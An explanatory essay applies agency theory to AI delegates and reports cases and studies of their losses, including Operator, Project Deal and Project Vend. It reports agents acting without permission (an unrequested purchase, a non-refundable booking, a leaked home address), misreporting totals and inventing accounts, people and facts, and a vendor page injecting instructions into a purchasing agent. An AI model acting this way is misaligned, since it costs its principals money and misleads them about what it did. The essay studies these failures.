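# When AI delegates lose money through error rather than self-interest

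## What does agency theory assume about a delegate, and what does unreliability change?

Agency theory is the part of economics that deals with acting through others, as shareholders do through managers, patients through doctors, and house sellers through estate agents. Since the 1970s, economists in this field have mostly worried about representatives who are capable enough but have interests of their own. People and firms now also act through AI agents, programs built on language models that search, negotiate and pay on their behalf. These agents often lose money by making mistakes, and from the outside such losses can look the same as those caused by self-interest.

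A small purchase from February 2025 shows the difficulty. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked a web browser for its user, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator found some for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Operator then switched to the grocery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking. The eggs cost $13.19, and the rest was $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for the bag. Operator then reported the total as $19.68.

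Something in the system may have favoured Instacart, or Operator may have made a mistake. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Operator*, names Instacart as a collaborator and presents the product as useful to businesses that want more visitors to buy. An unrequested tip and priority fee, followed by a total that was too low, are roughly what a suspicious customer would expect from an agent that also served Instacart. But there is also evidence of error. In the same round of tests, Operator missed a minus sign and mistook an internet plan that cost $13 less than Fowler's for one that cost $13. Fowler also thinks Instacart's checkout screen probably hid some of the fees. And Operator turned down an Instacart membership, which a biased agent would presumably have accepted. OpenAI called the purchase a mistake, but it would have done so in either case. Error is the better-supported explanation,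 though a single purchase can't settle the question.

In this case, Fowler is the principal, the person or firm on whose behalf a delegate acts. Operator is the AI delegate, an AI agent with authority to negotiate, buy or sell for a principal. Instacart is the counterparty, the other side of the deal. The mandate is the instructions and limits that the principal gives the delegate; Fowler's covered searching but not buying. The reservation value is the worst price at which the principal would still want the deal. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal gets and what a competent, faithful delegate would have obtained.

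Suppose a bakery will pay at most $20,000 for a used van, and a competent, faithful delegate would have bought it for $17,000. A delegate that pays $18,500 loses the bakery $1,500, even though the price is below its reservation value and the owner may well be pleased. At $21,000, the loss is $4,000, and the bakery would have been better off not buying the van. A delegate that turns down the $17,000 offer loses the bakery the $3,000 it would have gained, and there is no invoice for anyone to query.

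The right comparison is harder to identify in the case of the eggs. Fowler never asked for a purchase, so a faithful delegate would have bought nothing, and the loss is the full $31.43 minus whatever the eggs were worth to him. Subtracting $5.99 from $31.43 gives the wrong answer because Mercato had a $20 minimum.

### The classical account

Most later work starts from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one person engages another to perform some service, and hands over some decision-making authority in doing so. If both are "utility maximizers", they argue, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. Three costs follow:

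- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent. A footnote stretches the term to cover budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules, so a spending cap counts as monitoring.
- Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that he will not take certain harmful actions, or that the principal will receive compensation if he does.
- Residual loss is the money value of the divergence that remains, once both sides have done as much monitoring and bonding as is worth their while.

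A shopkeeper who pays an auditor (monitoring), hires a manager who has put down a deposit (bonding), and still loses a little money to the manager's long lunches (residual loss) faces all three agency costs. Even the best arrangement rarely eliminates the residual loss, because at some point another dollar spent on auditing prevents less than a dollar of loss.

Agency loss closely resembles residual loss. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper that centres its account of AI systems on the mandate, draws the same parallel for its own notion of agency loss. But the benchmarks differ slightly. For residual loss, Jensen and Meckling compare the agent's decisions with those that would have been best for the principal, given optimal monitoring and bonding. Agency loss compares the result under whatever monitoring is in place with the work of a competent, faithful delegate.

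A principal cannot simply write a contract that forbids bad service, and Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, sorted the obstacles into two types. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does, and luck also affects the outcome, so he cannot infer bad conduct from a bad result. Arrow's typical hidden action is effort, which the agent would rather avoid but which improves the principal's odds of a good outcome. A patient, for instance, cannot check whether the physician was as diligent as possible. With hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may see the action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one. The manager of a state factory, for example, knows what the plant could produce and the central planner doesn't, and the manager has reason to conceal it because a lower target is easier to meet.

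Economists often use the insurance terms moral hazard and adverse selection for the two problems, though Arrow thought these terms fit only special cases. *Agency Theory*, a review by Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), describes the standard answers as screening before the contract (references, tests, a probation period) and, after it, monitoring or pay that depends on results.

### Where the theory takes ability for granted

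In Arrow's set-up the principal first announces a rule that ties the agent's fee to the observed result. The agent then chooses an action. In symbols, the agent picks the action *a* that makes

E[*w*(*x*) | *a*] − *c*(*a*)

as large as possible, where *x* is the outcome, *w*(*x*) is the fee for that outcome, *c*(*a*) is what the action costs the agent in effort, and E stands for the average over luck. The principal's lever is *w*. Make the fee rise more steeply with good results and a selfish agent finds it worthwhile to work harder.

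That expression has no term for an agent that chooses the right action but carries out a different one. Arrow explicitly assumes that both parties decide optimally given their constraints and that "intended transactions are realized". Ross (1973), who posed the canonical form of the problem, also has both sides maximise expected utility. If Operator made a mistake with the eggs, the assumption that failed was Arrow's second one, about intended transactions.

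Agency theory treats even carelessness as a matter of motive. Jensen and Meckling open their paper with a passage from Adam Smith on company directors, who manage other people's money and so don't watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of owners. Smith's directors could be vigilant but don't care enough to be. Treating carelessness this way is a reasonable simplification for human managers, because people make fewer mistakes when they have a reason to take care, and a bonus can give them one.

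Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, addresses skill more directly, but as something the agent hides. In her review, adverse selection means that the agent misrepresents his ability, as when a scientist falsely claims experience in a specialty and the employer cannot check. An agent who sincerely but wrongly believes himself competent has no obvious place in this account. She also states outright the underlying assumption that, without a conflict of goals, the agent will behave as the principal would like, whether or not anyone monitors him.

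Agency theory allows for human limits. Eisenhardt lists bounded rationality among its assumptions, as do Zhang and Papagiannidis, who define it as a limited capacity to foresee every contingency. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further, arguing that competing incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, since an agent with exactly the principal's incentives can still inadvertently act against her wishes when the two have different information. This is in tension with Eisenhardt's claim, but both can be true if hers concerns an agent who already knows what the principal wants and what the situation is. Missing information can produce outcomes like one reported in Realtid's *AI börjar shoppa loss*, from an experiment in which AI agents traded goods for 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic.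 One participant ended up with the same snowboard he or she already owned.

Missing information doesn't explain all unreliability. An agent that lacks information may still reason soundly from what it has, whereas Operator made its error with the minus sign visible on the screen.

### How an AI delegate works

An AI delegate is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A developer turns the model into a delegate by running it in a loop. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the principal's mandate and a record of everything so far. It then produces a next step, such as a search, an offer to the seller or a click on "buy". Ordinary software (the delegate's tools) carries out the step and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. According to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, Operator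 took in web pages as screenshots and acted with a mouse and keyboard. The record has to fit into a limited working memory, so in a long negotiation an early fact may drop out or survive only in a summary. The software also usually draws the model's words partly at random from a range of likely ones, so the same mandate on the same page can lead to different purchases. The delegate has no wage or career. It keeps no share of a saving, does not pay for overspending, and carries no memory of a bad deal into the next one unless someone stores a note of it. Developers do reward and penalise a model's outputs during training, but this happens before the principal has written a mandate.

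In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) conclude from Jensen and Meckling that incentive pay, *w*, does not affect an artificial agent, which leaves the principal with monitoring and bonding. They also argue that residual loss persists even though the agent has no interests of its own, because the written objective is never complete, the agent reads sources that the principal never sees, and the principal sees the agent's orders but not the reasoning behind them.

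They are right about pay, but their premise that an AI agent has no interests is too strong, or at least needs more argument. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that an AI inherits goals from different sources, some of them contradictory, and that AI agents have pursued a goal at their user's expense, sometimes by hiding their capabilities. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites evidence of covert scheming to argue that such conflicts can arise from training itself. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) takes no view on what a machine wants. It treats a personal shopping agent as a function from context to prices, and uses the term "adversarial delegation" when the average price of the agent's recommendations is higher for users whose data suggest wealth, though no user asked for that. The wealthy user pays more whether or not the agent has intentions.

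Bonding can also come from a different party, since a delegate with no money cannot compensate anyone but a company can do so in its place. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that American Express has said it will protect eligible cardholders from charges due to errors by specified AI agents. By contrast, Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* reports that the retailer's terms treat anything an authorised agent buys as a purchase the customer authorised, although the customer can still return the goods under the usual policy.

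### Four sources of loss

An AI delegate can lose its principal's money in at least four ways:

- Conflicting aims: a shopping assistant lists the dearer kettle first because its maker earns a commission on it.
- Error: Operator misses a minus sign and reports a $13 discount as a $13 plan.
- Manipulation by the other side: in an invented case from Darapaneni and colleagues, text on a vendor's web page tells a purchasing agent to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and the agent pays 20% over the market price forty times before the monthly review.
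- An unclear mandate: a startup founder told his agent to secure him a speaking slot at Davos, and CBS News reports that it landed one for $30,000, which he could not afford.

Conflict loss is the part of agency loss that arises because the delegate, or whoever built it, pursues an aim other than the principal's. Incompetence loss is the part that arises from the delegate's errors, without a competing aim. Manipulation involves both, since the vendor has a hostile aim and the agent is gullible. The Davos booking is also hard to classify. The head of the company that makes the agent said that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions, an explanation that suits the company. A good human assistant with the same vague brief would have called the user before committing $30,000, and to that extent the loss is due to the delegate's error. If even a competent,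 faithful delegate would have gone ahead, the loss is due to the mandate and is not, strictly speaking, an agency loss.

A second distinction, between random and directional error, describes the pattern of the mistakes regardless of their cause. Random error varies from deal to deal and averages out, as when a delegate overpays on Monday and gets a bargain on Tuesday. Directional error leans the same way across deals. Statisticians measure the first as variance and the second as bias. A delegate that always overlooks delivery fees will overpay as regularly as one whose maker takes a commission, so directional error does not prove disloyalty.

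Real delegates seem to fail partly by chance and partly in consistent ways. Visa tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping scenarios, with three attempts at each. The models passed 57.2% of all runs, and passed all three attempts at a scenario 34.2% of the time. That second figure would have been about 19% if every run had the same independent chance of passing, and 57% if the outcome depended only on the model and the scenario. Visa has an interest in the subject because it sells payment services for AI agents, and we can't tell from the pass rates whether the failures tended towards overpaying.

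The remedy depends on the cause of the loss. If OpenAI had blamed the egg purchase on divided loyalty and cut its ties with Instacart, Operator would have kept misreading checkout screens. Now suppose a customer whose assistant earns commissions blames his overpayment on clumsiness, which the management scholar John Hendry called "honest incompetence" in human agents. If he upgrades to a more capable model from the same maker, the new model may only be better at selling him the expensive kettle. Making a delegate more loyal or more competent also doesn't inform it of a budget that its principal never mentioned.

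OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements. A request for approval before payment would have helped Fowler on either reading of the case if it had shown the right amount, but Operator's own figure was $11.75 too low.

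## How do AI delegates go wrong in deals, and what does it usually cost?

Operator's unapproved egg purchase and its wrong total were two separate errors. Researchers have since tested AI delegates in thousands of simulated deals and a couple of hundred real ones, and counted some of their errors. A delegate can break a hard limit, pay more than it needs to, make something up, lose track of what the parties agreed, or handle the same task differently each time. Some errors are much easier to spot than others. Spending over the budget shows up on the bank statement, but a principal who overpays by 10% may never find out.

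### Breaking a budget or selling below cost

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI buyers haggle with AI sellers over real cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price. The buyer also knew its own budget, and the seller knew the wholesale cost, which an OpenAI model had estimated. The buyer was told to get the lowest price it could and reject anything over budget, and the seller was told to maximise profit without going below cost. They took turns for up to 30 rounds. Nine models played both roles, against each other and against themselves, across 50 products and five budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

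Zhu and colleagues gave buyers one of five budgets, set from the product's retail and wholesale prices. For a laptop that retails at $1,000 and costs the seller $800, these would be $1,200 (120% of retail), $1,000, $900 (halfway between retail and wholesale), $800 and $640 (80% of wholesale). At $640 no sound deal exists, because any price the buyer can afford loses the seller money. The researchers included this level to see whether the agents would walk away.

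AI delegates sometimes went over budget when buying and below cost when selling. The table shows how often each model made each error, across all five budgets.

| Model | Bought over budget (%) | Sold below cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
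| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

(Zhu and colleagues also write that GPT-3.5 went over budget in more than 10% of cases, which conflicts with their own figure of 6.25%.)

No model exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price, so all overspending happened at the three lowest of the five budget levels. If the levels count equally, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget about 20% of the time at those three. Most sellers did worst at the lowest budget, where Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of cases. o4-mini occasionally sold below cost at that level, but never at the others.

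A seller whose AI delegate sells an $800 laptop for $640 loses $160, but loses nothing if the delegate walks away. A buyer whose delegate overpays loses the difference between the price and what the laptop is worth to him, and may also overdraw his account.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary shopping, because at the lowest budget no deal can satisfy both sides' limits, and at the wholesale budget only one price can. A low rate of overspending can also reflect reluctance to close deals rather than skill. GPT-4o-mini has the best figure in the table, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget. If it was equally reluctant as a buyer, it had fewer chances to overspend. Deals that a delegate fails to close also cost money, as with the bakery's missed van.

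All nine models are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the newest, o3 and o4-mini, from spring 2025. Current models probably do better than Qwen2.5-7B did, since the weakest models in the study broke the most limits. But stronger models didn't always do better. DeepSeek-R1, by most accounts the stronger bargainer of the two DeepSeek models, went over budget three times as often as DeepSeek-V3. The newer tests described below measure other things, so they don't show how often a current model would break an explicit budget.

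### Paying more than necessary

A delegate can stay within budget and still get a bad price. Zhu and colleagues found buyers paying more than the retail price, mostly when their budget was 120% of that price. In the transcripts, the seller asks early on how much the buyer has, and the buyer answers despite instructions to keep the figure private unless necessary. The seller then quotes a price close to that figure and the buyer accepts. For example, a buyer that reveals it has $1,200 might pay $1,150 for a laptop that retails for $1,000. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models did this to some degree, while the other five did not.

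Settling too early was a more general problem. Averaged over all the models, the discount that buyers won shrank as their budgets grew. The gap between the best and worst budget levels was nearly nine percentage points, or about $90 on the laptop. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to buyers accepting the first price below their budget instead of pushing for a better one. Part of the gap probably comes from the experiment's design, since a buyer that keeps to an $800 budget can only close a deal at 20% off or better. Still, the error is directional, and a principal who names a generous cap as a safety margin may end up paying a higher price.

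Some buyers kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until the 30 rounds ran out. Qwen2.5-7B was especially prone to this when its budget was low. This wastes computing time, and in a real market another customer might buy the laptop in the meantime.

To estimate what weak bargaining costs overall, Zhu and colleagues used 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing of models they compared. Relative to a baseline with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more as the buyer and took in 7% to 14% less as the seller.

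Weak sellers can lose more than weak buyers because haggling starts from the retail price. DeepSeek-R1 got only about 6% off when it bought from itself, so a weak buyer that never pays above retail can't lose much more than that discount. GPT-3.5 lost about half of it. A weak seller can let the price drop much further. The percentages also understate the damage to sellers because they refer to revenue. If the seller of our laptop gets $860 instead of $1,000, its revenue falls by 14% and its profit by 70%, from $200 to $60. However, the average payment in these 39 cases was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates the result, and the figures may not apply to laptops.

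### What a weaker model cost in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the experiment behind the duplicate snowboard, used people's real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each of them $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. These answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without human approval. In the market whose trades counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met to hand over the goods.

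Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same people. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned about this only after filling in a survey. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, so no one actually lost money because of Haiku.

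Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. If the model made no difference, gaps this large would occur by chance about 3% and 1.5% of the time, respectively. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so using the weaker model cost its principal roughly 12% or 13% of the average price. The gap could be much larger on a single item. With the same buyer and seller, a broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku.

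This is some of the best evidence on incompetence loss, because so little else differed between the two groups. In an ordinary market, people with better agents may also have better things to sell or give better instructions. Here the seller, the item and the mandate stayed the same from one market to the next, and chance decided which model did the bargaining. Motives were also roughly constant, since both models come from the same company and neither earned a commission. However, the agents chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have got better prices partly by finding better opportunities. Anthropic warns that this could overstate the effect on price, although finding a good buyer is arguably also part of a delegate's skill. The comparison also measures Haiku only against Opus, so if Opus got worse prices than an ideal delegate would have, Haiku's full agency loss was larger.

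The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is even-handed, they rated individual deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. After Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce. A normal customer sees only one result, and would presumably find it even harder to tell that a better agent would have paid less.

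Tougher instructions didn't help much either. Some participants told their agents to lowball and negotiate hard, while others wanted to come across as nice to their colleagues. Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage fell to about $1, too little to distinguish from zero. These sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who asked for aggression didn't pay less. The agents weren't simply ignoring their instructions, since one negotiated in the manner of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, as its user had asked.

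Instructions may still matter, because Anthropic didn't assign the aggressive style at random and 69 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Anthropic also points out that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that prompting strategies affected how agents performed.

Project Deal was a pilot among coworkers who volunteered, were spending money they had been given, and had little reason to exploit each other. The gaps could easily be larger in a market of strangers. Anthropic sells both models and has a commercial interest in showing that the better one is worth having, but the random assignment makes it hard to dismiss the result for that reason.

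### Inventing terms and acting without permission

A hallucinated term is a price, promise, account or fact that the delegate makes up during a deal. Operator's $19.68 total was one. In a harmless example from Project Deal, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog when one agent excused its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place, and mentioned a chair it had acquired there. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human on the internet. The same habit would be expensive if an agent invented a warranty or a delivery date, because its principal might have to honour the promise or refund the buyer.

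Good rates for this kind of error are scarce. Anthropic doesn't count the inventions in Project Deal, and Zhu and colleagues didn't include them among the anomalies they measured. The closest figure is for false facts about shops. According to Head Topics' *AI shopping agents struggle to detect fake stores*, a firm called Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy particular brands online. More than 18% of the answers relied on a fake, infringing or invalid website as if it were the brand's official one. Podqi's business is monitoring infringement, and its figure combines scams with sites that are merely invalid, so the share of answers that would have cost a shopper money is probably lower. A shopper who pays a fake shop can lose the whole purchase price.

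Delegates also take actions that their principals never approved. Infostart, a Hungarian news site, reports that Muse, an agent made by Meta, booked a non-refundable Airbnb for a Meta employee without permission. In another case, Muse gave a Toronto man's home address to a Facebook Marketplace buyer, and a stranger turned up outside his house late in the evening. Meta replied that the seller had authorised Muse to send messages on his behalf. Iowa Public Radio's *What to know before using AI agents for holiday shopping* (2026) also mentions a hotel booking and a leaked address, again based on users' reports.

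These are anecdotes, and nobody has said how many bookings Muse makes without trouble, but they show that one unapproved action can cost the full price of a stay. Infostart notes that protection against unauthorised card charges may not cover an agent's mistaken purchase, because the user gave the agent permission to spend.

### Losing track of what was agreed

Most deals take several messages, and both sides need the same understanding of what they have agreed. Linguists call establishing this shared understanding grounding. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested it with a four-round game in which two agents share a limited stock of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent has private projects that need particular mixtures (three wood and two stone might earn 50 points). In each round, the agents exchange up to five messages each and then place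 their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any resource, both score zero for the round.

The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, all newer than those in Zhu and colleagues' study. Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios in which each model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with all the information. In pairs, the models over-ordered in 15.7% of 2,880 rounds. The rate was 24.7% when the agents' goals conflicted most and 6.9% when both could fully achieve their goals.

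In the compatible rounds, where there was no conflict of interest, pairs of the same model still earned only 87.2% of the available points, losing about 13% through poor coordination alone. With the strongest conflict, they earned 63.2%. Without messages, they earned only 56.8% and 18.0%, respectively.

Yao and colleagues trace the shortfall to four problems. Agents stick to early proposals. They split resources equally when an unequal split would earn the two sides more in total. They do worse when one of them has lost the history of earlier rounds. They also lose track of what a word or a commitment refers to, as when an agent agrees to leave "the stone" for its partner's project and later orders that stone for its own. The equivalent in a sale would be a delegate that negotiates free delivery and then approves an invoice that charges for it.

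Memory didn't always help, though. When one agent's memory was reset each round, GPT-5 mini and Qwen found the best plan less often, by 6 to 8 percentage points, but Sonnet did no worse. In compatible games, Qwen pairs with intact memories repeated a plan that could have been better 61% of the time, compared with 21% when one agent's memory was reset, though the 21% comes from only 24 rounds.

Many of the failures were temporary. After a round that both sides lost by over-ordering, the next round earned points 83.3% of the time, and 81.7% of games included at least one round with the best possible result. That is encouraging for a firm that reorders from the same supplier every week, but it doesn't help someone buying a single used van, who has no next round.

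The game uses points and has no buyer or seller, so its percentages can't be converted into dollars. A test by the wholesale marketplace Alibaba.com is closer to commerce and includes a newer model. PYMNTS's *Commerce Test Shows Where AI Agents Break Down* reports that Alibaba.com gave 13 models 107 real merchant tasks, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 61.7% of them. The agents failed at tasks that require keeping track of information over many steps, such as disputes over returns, shipping routes with several legs, and landed costs (the full cost of goods on arrival, including freight and duty). A merchant whose delegate leaves out the duty may set a price that loses money on every unit.

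### Different results on identical tasks

The Visa test from November 2026 covers an earlier stage of the deal, where the delegate has to find out what the customer needs. In one scenario, a customer wants a new television. She mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a membership she holds, but not her budget, the video format of her family recordings, or that she needs the television for gaming. To pass, the delegate must uncover every requirement by asking her and then make the right decision, which is to buy nothing if nothing fits.

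This standard is strict, since a model that picks a suitable television without asking about gaming still fails. The overall failure rate of 42.8% therefore overstates the rate of bad purchases. Visa says that 54% of the failed runs ended in a purchase, or about 23% of all runs, and some of those purchases may have been fine by luck. In the other failed runs, about 20% of the total, the AI bought nothing, and some customers may have missed a product that would have suited them.

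Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that Gemini and Muse agents scored highest. The best models passed 82.2% of their attempts and the worst passed 28.9%. Each model had only 45 attempts, so each score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and the order at the top could easily change in a second round of tests.

In at least 34.5% of the sets of three attempts, the same model both passed and failed the same scenario. Visa's release doesn't give this figure, but it follows from the pass rates. Models passed 57.2% of all runs and passed all three attempts in 34.2% of sets. The difference, 23% of all runs, must be passes from mixed sets. At most two of the three attempts in a mixed set can be passes, so the share of mixed sets must be at least one and a half times 23%. In those sets, whether the customer got good service depended on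 which attempt she got, so a principal who tries a delegate once and likes the result has learned rather little about how the next purchase will go.

Models that asked more questions tended to do better. The five that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. The five models that cost the most to run passed 67.1%, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest. About one run in three still failed with the expensive models, and the test stops before checkout and payment, where Operator went wrong with the eggs.

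## What happened when AI agents were put in charge of shops?

Most of the tests so far covered one deal or one task at a time. A shopkeeper has to price, order and sell for months, and a bad decision in the first week can still cost money in the tenth. Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI safety by handing real businesses to AI agents, have had agents run office vending machines. Andon Labs has since opened a boutique and a café.

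### Project Vend, phase one

Anthropic began Project Vend in its San Francisco office in early 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent built on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius ran the shop. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes part of the mandate: Claudius owned the machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

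Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its working memory. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking for physical help. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

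Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers when someone asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, set up a pre-order service at a customer's suggestion, and refused requests for dangerous items. But it also made a lot of expensive mistakes:

- Customers paid through the payment app Venmo, and for a time Claudius told them to send money to an account it had made up.
- An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy block of metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss.
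- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.
- It raised a price because of high demand only once, by 45 cents. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out.
- It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, though by one employee's reckoning they made up 99% of its customers. People also talked it into extra discount codes, and it gave some things away, including a tungsten cube.

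When an employee questioned the 25% discount, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Claudius may have forgotten the lesson, whereas a human employee who did this might be humouring the boss. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of this phase.

The strangest episode began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, though no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to email Anthropic's security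 team many times. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fools' Day and inventing a meeting in which security had explained its behaviour as a prank. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. It seems to have cost little, but a shopkeeper that drops its only supplier because of an invented conversation could lose far more than it would on discounts.

The shop's net value fell during the trial. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and then sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

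### Did training to be helpful cause the losses?

Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in so easily because its developers had trained the underlying model to be a helpful assistant. This is plausible, since the person typing in an ordinary chat is the principal, and the model's job is to do what that person asks. If the model behaves the same way in a shop, where the person typing is usually the counterparty, it gives away the principal's money.

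Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) describes the same pattern across seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms, with six different models and more than 500 users. The machines took in over $14,000 in total, or about $2,000 each. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, although the Andon Labs team regularly intervened. All of them, including those running on OpenAI models, went to great lengths to please customers, so the habit isn't peculiar to Claude. A common mistake was to give discounts after explicit instructions not to. One agent created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. Another sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped, which suggests that the agents could reason about profit but neglected it while handling a steady stream of requests.

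Helpfulness doesn't explain everything, though. Accepting $100 for the Irn-Bru would have pleased the customer and earned the shop about $85, and no customer had asked the agent to invent a Venmo account. These look like errors of judgement and memory. Nobody has tested the helpfulness explanation by giving the same shop to a model with different training, and Anthropic itself presents it as speculation.

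Losses from excessive helpfulness may also not be incompetence losses. Andon Labs discusses them as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the principal intended. If training has given a model something like an aim of pleasing whoever is talking to it, the resulting losses are close to conflict losses. But no one built Claudius to enrich its customers, and neither company wanted it to sell tungsten cheaply to staff. Under either classification, the errors nearly always favour the person asking.

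The losses are hard to generalize to other businesses. Customers at AI companies enjoy fooling AI agents, and Andon Labs reports that on most days several people tried at each site. An ordinary office would presumably produce fewer attempts. On the other hand, people stopped some of the worst deals before they lost any money, so an unsupervised agent with the same customers would have lost more. Pranksters once copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a human had to approve the final purchase.

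### Phase two: newer models, procedures and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes how the business recovered. Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and rewrote its instructions. The new instructions required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before replying to a request for a new product. The stock list now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius also got a web browser for comparing suppliers, a database of customers and their orders, and a way to collect payment before ordering anything. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts and other merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London.

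The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business made heavy losses in April and May 2025 but a profit every week from October. Some products still did badly, such as hats with the shop's own brand name, which sold at a loss of about 50%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the profits allow for the cost of running the models or the time of the people who stacked the shelves.

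Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it and ask it to approve financial decisions. One purpose was to stop the indiscriminate discounts. Anthropic compared the shop's concessions before and after Seymour arrived:

| Concession | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
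| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Seymour turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of a customer but approved about eight times as many, or nearly nine in ten. The switch from discounts to refunds may have made matters worse, because a 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a refund costs it $10. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite Seymour's management.

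Anthropic gives the number of concessions but not their value, so we can't tell from these figures whether Seymour made the shop more generous or less. The business was growing, so part of the rise in refunds may reflect more sales. Some of the fall in discounts may be due to the customers, who according to Anthropic had begun to tire of pestering Claudius for deals.

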